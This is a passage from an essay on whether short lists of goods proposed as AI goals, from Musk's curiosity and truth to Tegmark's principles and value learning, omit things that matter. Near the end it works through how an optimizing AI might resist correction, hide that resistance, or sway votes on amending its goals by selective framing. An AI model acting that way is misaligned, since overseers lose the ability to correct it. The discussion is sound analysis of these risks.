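Hedonists have long faced a milder version of this problem. Someone who consciously tries to get as much pleasure as possible from a book or a game can't become absorbed in it, and so enjoys it less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists can reply that pleasure is best pursued indirectly, and that we may get more of it if we believe these activities are valuable in themselves.

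The author of a list can borrow this idea by using explanations to find missing entries, without including the explanations themselves in the optimizer's objective. The city's planner might start with the perfectionist's suggestion that human senses need wild places, then find that some residents long for such places and that people from the countryside miss them. This is enough to justify trying Fletcher's test of the two sisters, though it doesn't prove that contact with wild nature is good in itself. If contact with nature passes, it gets its own entry, and the optimizer has a reason to keep a forest even where a garden would be prettier.

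A faulty explanation does much less harm in this role. If a desire theory suggests adding the destruction of icicles to the list, people can leave it off. They can also compare explanations that go wrong in different ways. A perfectionist has no particular reason to recommend destroying icicles, and a desire theorist has an obvious reason to object to toothache.

Reichlin's method is close to this. He uses desirability to decide which goods to list, and accepts that new circumstances may require new entries. But he warns against dropping the list and applying the five conditions afresh in every situation, because that would make mistaken judgments more likely.

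The check works only if the optimizer can't influence the results. Once the optimizer has shaped what people want and remember, their desires and regrets will tend to support the list it already has. The woman in the repeated day misses nothing, so Reichlin's fifth condition would never reveal that she has lost anything. People would need to do much of the checking before they switched the optimizer on, or consult others whose lives it hadn't arranged.

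Explaining why things are good might still not reveal every good. Opera did not yet exist in 1590, and nobody in Florence could have noticed that it was missing. Perfectionism, which explains goods as the development and exercise of human capacities, would not have helped, because the city's actors and singers were already exercising the capacities that opera needs.

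## What do the short lists proposed as AI goals omit?

Finnis and Ross can reply that nobody should hand their lists to an optimizer, but this reply is harder to make for people who propose a list as a goal for AI. Most of the lists proposed for AI have two to four items, far fewer than Frankena's. We can again ask of each list what would be missing from a world that scored as high as possible on its items.

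### Truth, beauty and curiosity

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he proposed to make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes his reasons in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk expected an AI trying to understand the universe to favor humanity, because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He thought this was better than programming morality into the AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip to the opposite.

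In November 2025, Elon Musk added beauty to his list of goals for AI. He named his three most important ingredients for AI on a podcast with the Indian businessman Nikhil Kamath, as reported in Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). ThePrint gives them as "truth, beauty, and curiosity".

Musk returned to truth and curiosity in an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) translated in *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's Latest Interview"). He used HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to explain why truth matters. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to hide the monolith from them. It can obey both by killing them and delivering their bodies. Musk concluded that nobody should force an AI to lie or accept contradictions. He also thought a curious AI would want to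 help humanity develop and see what it becomes.

HAL's story is a good reason not to give an AI conflicting orders, but a consistent machine can still have a terrible goal. Protecting people therefore depends mostly on the AI's curiosity. Musk argues that a curious AI will keep people because they are interesting. This makes humanity a means to the AI's goal, as freedom was for the happiness maximizer. The AI has a reason to keep people only while they are the best available source of whatever interests it, and only in the condition that interests it most.

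Alexander likes the plan's motives but thinks it would be a disaster if it worked. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he points out, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations only as detailed as it needed. Its interests might also have little to do with what we value. If our fingerprints were complicated and our cooking depended on a few simple taste receptors, it might grow fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

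Even an AI that started out fascinated by human happiness might lose interest. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of very contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to other experiments. Suppose the AI learns half as much from watching people each century as it did the century before. After ten centuries it will have learned 99.9% of everything it could ever learn from watching them, and it may prefer to use the Earth for something else.

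Musk's supporters could answer that people, unlike rats in a colony, keep inventing new music, sciences and jokes if nobody interferes with them, so there is always more to learn. A naturalist also learns things from wild animals that she could never learn from caged ones. A curious AI might therefore leave people alone. Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligence might let us get on with our lives, much as we do with chimpanzees in the jungle.

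This is the best case for his plan, but the comparison with chimpanzees isn't very reassuring. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and want their forests for other things. For decades, researchers infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis because the animals were so useful to study. A naturalist who films a starving chimpanzee doesn't usually feed it. An AI that cared only about what was interesting would have no reason to prevent a war, since an observer may learn more from thirty years of war than from thirty years of peace.

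Truth as a goal has a similar problem. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that happy, healthy, free people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. The AI would produce more by using the same resources for telescopes and computers.

Adding beauty gives the AI a reason to keep some things that curiosity might not protect, such as forests and symphonies. But all three of Musk's items describe the AI's own mind and leave out everyone else's life. Moore's uninhabited world of mountains, rivers and sunsets has plenty of beauty. If its only inhabitant were a machine that studied everything, believed nothing false and appreciated the scenery, that world could score very well on all three items without containing any friendship, play or love.

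Musk has also praised a goal that does concern people. In a December 2026 interview with *Tablet* magazine, which 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) translated in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he called it a good idea for an AI to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as nobody harms anyone else. He recalled that someone had suggested this at a conference in Puerto Rico.

An optimizer with the goal of maximizing freedom would have to keep people alive, and it couldn't lock them in vats. But it would need a way to measure freedom. If it counted options, it could raise the total by offering everyone a billion flavors of ice cream. It might also discourage promises and marriages, since each of them rules out things a person could otherwise do. People with enormous freedom might still be lonely, and the goal would give the optimizer no reason to prevent this.

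### Lists that mention how others fare

David Shapiro, who writes and makes videos about AI, proposed three aims in *Benevolent by Design* (2022): reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding. He wanted an AI to pursue all three together. An AI whose only aim was to reduce suffering could do so by killing everything able to suffer, and the aim of prosperity is supposed to prevent that.

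This works only if the AI gives prosperity enough weight. If it weighs a minute of pain more heavily than any amount of prosperity, it will still rank killing everyone as the best option. Shapiro's list of three aims, like Finnis's list of seven goods, doesn't include the weights needed to trade one item off against another.

Even with sensible weights, the world that scores highest is one where everyone is rich, nobody is in pain, and there is vast understanding. There may be no wild animals, because wild animals suffer when they starve or are eaten. A widow doesn't grieve for her husband, because the AI has given her a drug that stops her from missing him. The understanding may all be in the AI, which can produce it faster than people can. Friendship, play and freedom survive only as far as they make people richer or better informed.

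Shapiro could say that prosperity means living well, and that a widow who can't grieve isn't living well. On that definition, the list may omit nothing, but "prosperity" gives the AI little more guidance than "whatever is good" would.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that advanced AI should aim at "voluntary joyous growth", and he later made joy, growth and choice the central values of *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). By growth he meant, roughly, the creation of new patterns. He chose abstract values because he thought a general principle was more likely to survive an AI's repeated rewriting of itself than a specific rule about being kind to humans.

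Growth and choice are advantages over Musk's list. Growth rules out the repeated day, and choice protects people who are alive now, because an optimizer that respects it can't replace them against their will. But people eventually die, and the three values don't require later beings to resemble them. The optimizer might fill the future with digital minds that joyfully invent patterns forever, each alone in a virtual world that it is free to leave but doesn't want to. These minds would have abundant joy, growth and choice, but no friends and almost no knowledge of the world outside.

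Goertzel might regret this less than most of us would. He sees humanity as one stage of something larger, so some of what we would miss may not be an omission by his standards.

### Asking what people today would think

The physicist Max Tegmark took another approach in *Life 3.0* (2017). He tried to distill widely shared ethical ideas into four principles:

- **Utilitarianism:** there should be as much positive conscious experience as possible, and as little suffering.
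- **Diversity:** a varied set of positive experiences is better than many repetitions of one, even if that one is the best.
- **Autonomy:** conscious beings and societies should be free to pursue their own goals unless this conflicts with some overriding principle.
- **Legacy:** the future should be one that most people today would consider happy, and not one that nearly everyone today would consider terrible.

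Diversity explicitly excludes the repeated day, and utilitarianism excludes Moore's empty world. Legacy is the most interesting of the four because it doesn't name a good. If nearly everyone today would be horrified by a future without friendship, the principle protects friendship even though friendship isn't on the list. It would also exclude Goertzel's solitary digital minds if most people found them terrible.

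However, legacy protects only what most people would notice and mind losing. Most people might happily accept a future with gardens but no wild land, or with plenty of company but nowhere to be alone. They would also have to judge the future from a description. They might approve of it after seeing a film of people laughing at dinner, without learning that each guest's friends were machines designed to agree with him.

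The principle is weakest for goods that don't exist yet. The people of Florence in 1590 would surely have been content with a future without opera. Autonomy helps because it would leave musicians free to experiment.

### Scoring an AI on human flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious organizations. The benchmark uses 1,229 questions to score language models on seven dimensions. Six correspond to the domains of the Global Flourishing Study: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and financial stability. The seventh, faith and spirituality, adds a good that the study's core list left out. Other language models grade the answers. The researchers tested 28 models, and the best scored 72 out of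 100. The models did particularly badly on faith, character and meaning.

The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product. A model that scores 90 on six dimensions and 30 on the other has an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77. A zero on any one dimension makes the result zero, as in Forethought's model of value as a product.

This protection covers only the goods on the list. Play, beauty, freedom and wild nature have no dimension of their own, so ignoring them doesn't directly lower a model's score. A developer who trained a model to maximize its score might get one that inserted a remark about purpose into mortgage advice but had no sense of humor.

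The benchmark also grades what a model writes, not what happens to the people who read it. A model could get full marks for giving a lonely man perfect advice about making friends, even if he stayed at home every evening talking to it. This doesn't count against the benchmark as a test of answers, but it does if someone treats the score as a measure of how well people's lives are going.

### What if nobody maximizes the list?

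It may be unfair to read all these proposals as quantities to maximize. A mother who hopes her son will be honest, curious and fond of music doesn't want him to pursue these traits at the expense of everything else. Musk's word "maximally" does suggest maximizing, but he may only mean that an AI should have these traits to a high degree. A list of three words is also easy to remember, and an AI trained on human writing could understand the words broadly.

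Some of the criticisms are then much weaker. Alexander imagines an AI whose idea of curiosity is to know where every atom in the solar system is. It might empty the solar system so that there are no atoms left to locate. Another AI might measure interest by mathematical complexity and replace people with random noise, which is more complex. Each AI takes a single definition to an extreme. An AI with a good scientist's curiosity would not do either of these things.

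Musk's list omits kindness, which matters on either reading because a good scientist needs more than curiosity. From 1932 to 1972, doctors at the United States Public Health Service studied the effects of untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. They didn't offer the men penicillin even after it became the standard treatment. They also lied to them, which a commitment to truth might have prevented. But honesty alone wouldn't have cured anybody. The men needed doctors who cared what happened to them, and interest in their disease couldn't replace that care.

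Musk seems to want this too. According to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), he told *Tablet* that his favorite future is the one in Banks's Culture novels. The AIs there are curious, but people flourish because the AIs also look after them.

The other lists do better as guides to character, since Shapiro, Goertzel and Tegmark all include some concern for how others fare. Their gaps also matter less when the lists are read this way. Someone who has learned to be considerate doesn't need a separate entry for solitude to leave a tired friend alone. An AI that understood Shapiro's three aims as guides to character would probably see what was wrong with drugging the widow. Premise 2 fails for such an AI because it isn't reducing anything to raise a score.

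Alexander's second objection is about how to produce such an AI. Engineers train an AI by rewarding some behavior and punishing other behavior, and many different goals fit the same rewards. An AI that explores lost cities and icy moons during training looks curious, but it might be curious only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children, because children would make the world more complicated. Alexander admits that this problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else. But a broad, humane reading of three words helps only if the AI acquires that reading, and good behavior in training doesn't prove that it has.

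A memorable word can also end a discussion by sounding like an answer. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* calls curiosity a "semantic stopsign" for this reason. According to the post, there is no good answer to how curiosity would make an AI safe or how xAI would make an AI curious.

A short list is safest when combined with other constraints. An AI could have Shapiro's aims and also obey the law, respect people's refusals and accept being switched off, much as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models combines good character with human oversight. If the AI then neglected something, the people affected could object and it would have to listen. These constraints would have to provide most of the protection against omissions, though, and take priority whenever they conflicted with the list.

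Alexander also points out that if Musk first builds an AI that follows instructions, he can tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If he builds a maximally curious AI first, he may not be able to change its goal. Musk wanted to avoid imposing anyone's morality, but by choosing curiosity he would still be choosing the AI's goal for everybody else, and nobody could reverse that choice.

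## Can an open or revisable list answer the objection?

An author can leave a list open, expecting people to add, remove or rewrite entries. The list still omits some good when an optimizer receives it, so premise 1 remains true. But if people notice the omission and correct it early, the good may never fall low enough to ruin anything.

### Nussbaum and Sen

Nussbaum has treated her list as open since the 1990s and has revised it. After visiting development projects in India, she gave more prominence to bodily integrity, freedom from humiliation and control over one's environment. She had played these down in earlier versions partly because Western feminists often criticized them as male and Western. More discussion with the same critics would probably not have corrected this.

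Since Nussbaum doesn't offer a comprehensive account of value, leaving solitude off her list doesn't imply that it is worthless. Sen often lists capabilities for a particular purpose, and he helped design the Human Development Index around a very short list, but he refuses to draw up a final one. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005), he argues that leaving a capability off a final list gives it zero weight for every purpose, whatever the social conditions. An optimizer likewise gives an omitted good zero weight.

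Sen gives two examples of how a fixed list goes wrong. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet later made that ability very important. In his other example, which doesn't depend on technology, feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that people had hardly recognized before, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

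Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, leaves the choice of capabilities and their weights to public discussion. Nussbaum replies that a theory of justice has to commit to something, because some freedoms are bad, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment, and a society has to decide which ones to protect.

Suppose the men who run a village council decide that women don't need to own land. Nussbaum's list includes owning property, so it gives the women a claim that doesn't depend on the council. Sen can answer that a discussion in which women can't speak freely isn't the open scrutiny he has in mind. But then the women have to get a fair discussion before they have anything to appeal to. If what they want most is something Nussbaum never thought of, however, Sen's approach lets them put it on the agenda themselves.

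### Who should choose the items?

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns agrees with Sen that no single list can serve every purpose. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, she points out that this doesn't settle how to choose a list for a given purpose, and some scholars favor philosophical argument while others favor a procedure.

Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, proposes a procedure with five criteria, including that authors should state their list explicitly and explain the method that produced it. She used it to draw up a list for comparing women's and men's lives in Western societies. Her list includes time-autonomy, the ability to decide how to spend one's own time, which has no entry of its own on Nussbaum's list. The procedure helped to reveal a gap, but it can't show that none remain. One criterion is that the list should include every important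 element, and nobody can check this without already knowing what the important elements are.

In *Making Capability Lists*, Claassen (2011) defends philosophers against the charge that they bypass democracy. A philosopher who publishes a list proposes something that citizens can reject. Anyone who wants citizens to choose the list also needs some philosophy, including a theory of democracy that settles who takes part and on what terms.

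This defense works because philosophers have little power. If Claassen publishes a bad list, people can ignore it. But once an optimizer is acting on a bad list, people have to stop the optimizer as well as win the argument.

### Pointing to values without listing them

AI researchers have tried to avoid lists by giving the AI a way to find out what matters. The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, from Yudkowsky's 2004 paper of the same name. He illustrates "volition" with two boxes, one containing a diamond. You choose box A because you think the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense you want box B, and a helpful friend who knew where the diamond was would give it to you.

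An AI would extend this to everyone and everything. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and were more like the people they wished they were, and then act on the wishes that converged.

If an AI could predict what people would come to value or regret losing, it would answer the omission objection better than any list. Suppose people would miss solitude after fifty years without it. The AI could predict their regret and never take solitude away, so nobody would have to lose it first. The AI could also foresee that people would come to value something no philosopher has named.

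Nobody can check the AI's prediction of what wiser people would want. If it reports that they would stop caring about wild nature, we can't tell whether we are wrong to care about it or the AI has made a mistake. People's idealized wishes might also fail to converge, as Carlsmith feared. In a 2004 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's extrapolated wishes might include changing the procedure itself. That is useful if the first extrapolation is roughly right, but a badly wrong one could lead to a worse procedure.

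### Learning values from choices

In more practical methods, an AI learns from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes someone's choices and works out what goals would explain them. A common version assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value. If β is 1 and a woman chooses the forest path over the road nine times out of ten, the AI infers that she values the path ln 9, or about 2.2, units more than the road.

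In another method, people compare examples of an AI's behavior. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, mention an AI that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand such comparisons. Recognizing a good backflip is much easier than defining one, and the same may be true of friendship.

But choices are evidence only about goods that differ between the options. If both of the woman's routes are quiet, her choices don't show that she values quiet, and an AI that learned from them might build her a beautiful path beside a motorway. Arbital makes the same point about examples that people have labeled good or bad. If everyone in the examples of happy lives is conscious, the examples don't show that consciousness is required. A learned objective can therefore omit a good because every option or example included it.

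An AI also has to assume something about how people make mistakes before it can learn what they want from their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that a person's behavior always fits the absurd hypothesis that she wants the opposite of what she chooses and is consistently bad at getting it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a deeper objection to preferences as a target. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist. An extra $100 a year for nursing would settle the matter if she valued the two careers exactly equally, but it probably wouldn't, because she cares about them in ways she hasn't worked out how to compare. A method that assigns each career a number imposes a comparison she hasn't made. It also records which career she eventually chooses but not why, although her reasons are the best guide to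 what she would want in a new situation.

One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people affected. An AI used for tutoring would follow the norms of good teaching, and one used in a hospital would follow those of good medicine. Neither would need a theory of everything valuable. This weakens premise 2, because an AI that only helps with algebra has little power to remove solitude from the world. But thousands of such systems might together crowd out solitude by each interrupting people's remaining quiet time with helpful messages.

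Their criticism hasn't yet changed most research. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely on preferences instead. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, discusses an alternative, "thick" values, which come with reasons. A patient's preference to be alone in the evening is a thin fact. If her record also includes the reason, that she prays then, a hospital AI can infer that moving her to a shared room with a television would be a mistake. But Li warns that asking communities to articulate their values puts the work on them, so groups with less time and organization may have more of their goods left out.

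### Do language models already know what we value?

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argues that language models have made one part of the problem, specifying human values, much easier. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected this to be hard because values are so complex. Barnett thought GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person. If so, a programmer can ask a model whether a future is good, and nobody has to write Frankena's list or a longer one.

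He opens the post by warning that he isn't accusing MIRI of thinking AIs would fail to understand human values. His point is about having a usable judge of outcomes. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked, usually sensibly.

Critics replied, much as Bostrom had argued, that the hard part had always been making an AI care about the answer. Some also doubted that ordinary human judgment is good enough to guide a superintelligence, since people can recognize a bad plan for getting to the hospital without being able to define a future worth optimizing for. The two sides partly meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while his critics often meant what people would endorse after the long reflection that extrapolated volition tries to predict.

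Barnett's point is a substantial reply to the omission objection. A model's vast training text covers humor, solitude, wild nature and *saudade*, so its implicit list is far longer than any philosopher's. This makes Premise 1 much harder to illustrate with familiar goods. But the model is less reliable about goods that people rarely write about, and somebody has to ask it the right question. If a plan describes a city's hospitals and gardens but doesn't mention quiet, the model may assume the city has it and approve the plan, as a human reader would.

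Anthropic's 2025 study *Values in the Wild*, by Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues, gives some idea of how long such an implicit list could be. They used a language model to analyze 700,000 anonymized conversations with Claude. In the roughly 308,000 that involved subjective matters, they identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness and professionalism were among the most common. Others appeared mainly in particular contexts, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events.

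Most of these are standards for a good assistant rather than intrinsic goods, and the total depends on whether one counts clarity and transparency separately. The study is better evidence that Claude can bring up a value when it is relevant than that human life contains 3,307 goods. If someone turned all 3,307 into an objective, the list would still be finite, and it would be missing even more weights than Finnis's.

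In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train Claude, that replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It keeps a few firm rules for high-stakes cases. It also includes many considerations for Claude to weigh, such as privacy, creativity and animal welfare, but describes them as examples. Anthropic expects to revise the document and says parts of it may look deeply wrong in retrospect.

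Reasons help with omissions because they apply to cases that nobody listed. If Claude understands that privacy matters partly because people need room to think without an audience, it can see why someone might want solitude. But explanations can have gaps too, and training may not produce the understanding Anthropic hopes for. This is one reason the constitution generally puts safety first, which means Claude shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight even when it believes it is right.

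### A parliament of theories

Someone who can't choose between several theories could give each of them weight in a decision. In a moral parliament, an idea developed by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose Finnis's delegates have 60 seats, Nussbaum's have 40, and the optimizer proposes to replace all wild land with gardens. Finnis's delegates may see no objection, and they have enough votes to pass the proposal by a simple majority. If the rules require 70 votes, Nussbaum's delegates can block it, as her list includes living with concern for nature.

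Dale and Saad propose a parliament whose members are AIs with very different outlooks. No member can act alone, and the parliament acts only when most or all members agree. In a small test, three copies of GPT-4 might play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in moral rules that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They would read invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. Dale and Saad expect that an argument that corrupts one member will usually fail to corrupt the others, so the parliament will do nothing, and people can correct its inaction later.

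An agent that can revise its values can delete goods as well as add them, a risk of openness that Nussbaum and Sen hardly discuss. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from our tribal instincts. The AI might then notice that loyalty to friends and family has a similar origin, and reject that too. They therefore want an AI to err on the side of changing its values too little.

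A parliament protects goods that at least one member values. No member represents a good that none of them has heard of, although it may survive because the members are too divided to do anything that would destroy it. But the same divisions could delay a cure for malaria. Three copies of one model may also share more blind spots than their different roles suggest.

### When can people repair an omission?

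All these approaches allow for mistakes, so they rely to some extent on people correcting them. If an optimizer has already started to eliminate an omitted good, people can repair the omission only under four conditions:

- Somebody notices that the good is disappearing.
- Somebody who misses it is still there.
- The good can come back.
- The optimizer accepts the correction, and hasn't shaped the judgment of the people who decide on it.

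People may fail to notice a slow decline. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody saw the total loss. If quiet places shrink by 1% a year, a person loses about a quarter of them in thirty years and may dismiss their sense of loss as nostalgia. After three centuries only about 5% are left. Meanwhile, the listed goods, which are the ones people measure, may all be improving.

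People can adapt even to a severe loss. Sen cites a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Widows in India were notoriously badly off, yet only 2.5% of them said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers. None of the widows described her health as "indifferent", though 45.6% of the widowers did. The widows had probably learned to expect very little, so a vote among them on whether to add health to a list might have failed.

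A doctor from elsewhere could have seen what the widows didn't report. Sen recommends this kind of scrutiny, borrowing Adam Smith's idea that we should look at our own customs as distant people would. But a powerful optimizer may leave nobody who lives differently enough to do this. If it arranges everybody's life without solitude, there will be no neighboring country where people still go for long walks alone and find our lives strange. People could guard against this by keeping the optimizer out of some places.

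We can't always undo a loss once we notice it. We still read Greek tragedies, but the actors and chorus sang large parts of them, and nearly all the music has vanished. Scholars know it existed, and many would love to hear it, but adding it to a list won't bring it back. Solitude would be easier to restore, since it mostly takes empty space and free time. A friendship between two people who have died can't return, even if later generations make plenty of friends.

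The last condition depends on the optimizer. Arbital points out that a correction mechanism works only if the AI itself prefers to accept changes. Otherwise, an AI that values its present goals has a reason to protect them. Dale and Saad add that punishing visible resistance during training might teach an AI to hide its resistance.

An AI optimizing for the list could also obey every vote while influencing how people vote. Suppose that adding solitude to the list would lower the AI's score under the present list by 10 points, and that campaigning against the amendment would lower it by 1 point. The campaign would raise the AI's expected score if it reduced the amendment's chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. The AI could campaign without lying. It could show voters happy crowds, introduce lonely people to one another in the week before the vote, and leave out interviews with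 the few who miss being alone.

A milder problem could arise without any plot. Ahmed and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge other models, and warn that this may leave people fewer ways to contest the values involved. If the judge and the optimizer learned from the same examples, both may overlook solitude, and no person will be in a position to object.

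Each condition is easier to meet before the optimizer has done much. Early on, many people still remember the omitted good, the practices that sustain it continue, and most evidence comes from sources the optimizer doesn't control. An open list therefore has a much better chance with a slow optimizer that people can pause than with a fast one. The same applies to the proposal to update a proxy as the world changes.

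### Saving room for unknown goods

An author who expects the list to be missing something could give unknown goods some weight in advance. But an optimizer can't produce a good that no one has specified, so in practice the author would have to set aside some resources and forbid the optimizer to use them.

In the earlier example, the squared amounts of ten goods could add up to at most 100. An optimizer whose list omits one good produces a total of 30. If people hold a tenth of the budget in reserve, the nine listed goods total only about 28.5. If they later discover the missing good and use the reserve to produce it, the total rises to about 31.6. So if value is a sum, the reserve raises expected value only if the chance of finding and producing the missing good is above about 49%. If value is a product, the world is worth nothing without the missing good, so a much smaller chance could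 justify the reserve.

Keeping options open works differently, because it puts off changes that people couldn't reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why delay can be valuable when people expect to learn more. Suppose flooding a valley for a dam would bring benefits of 10 but has a 30% chance of destroying something worth 50 that nobody has recognized. Building the dam now is worth 10 − 15 = −5 on average, and never building it is worth 0. Waiting ten years would mean a loss of 2 but would reveal what the valley contains. People would then build the dam only if the valley contained nothing special, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 on average.

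Waiting is worth this much only if people learn something in those ten years. If they never notice the good, they build the dam anyway and lose 2 by waiting. A permanent reserve does better in that case because it protects the valley's unknown good even if nobody ever identifies it. However, the reserve might be in a valley that doesn't contain the good.

Some irreversible changes are also worth making at once. Nobody should have delayed eradicating smallpox in case the disease contained an undiscovered good, though two laboratories kept samples of the virus. Caution makes more sense for things people have long lived with and loved, such as forests, languages and customs, because they are the most likely to contain an unlisted good. Leaving people time and materials with no assigned purpose helps goods that don't exist yet to develop. No one in Florence in 1590 could have given opera a weight,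 but musicians would have needed only some free evenings and a rehearsal room to develop it.
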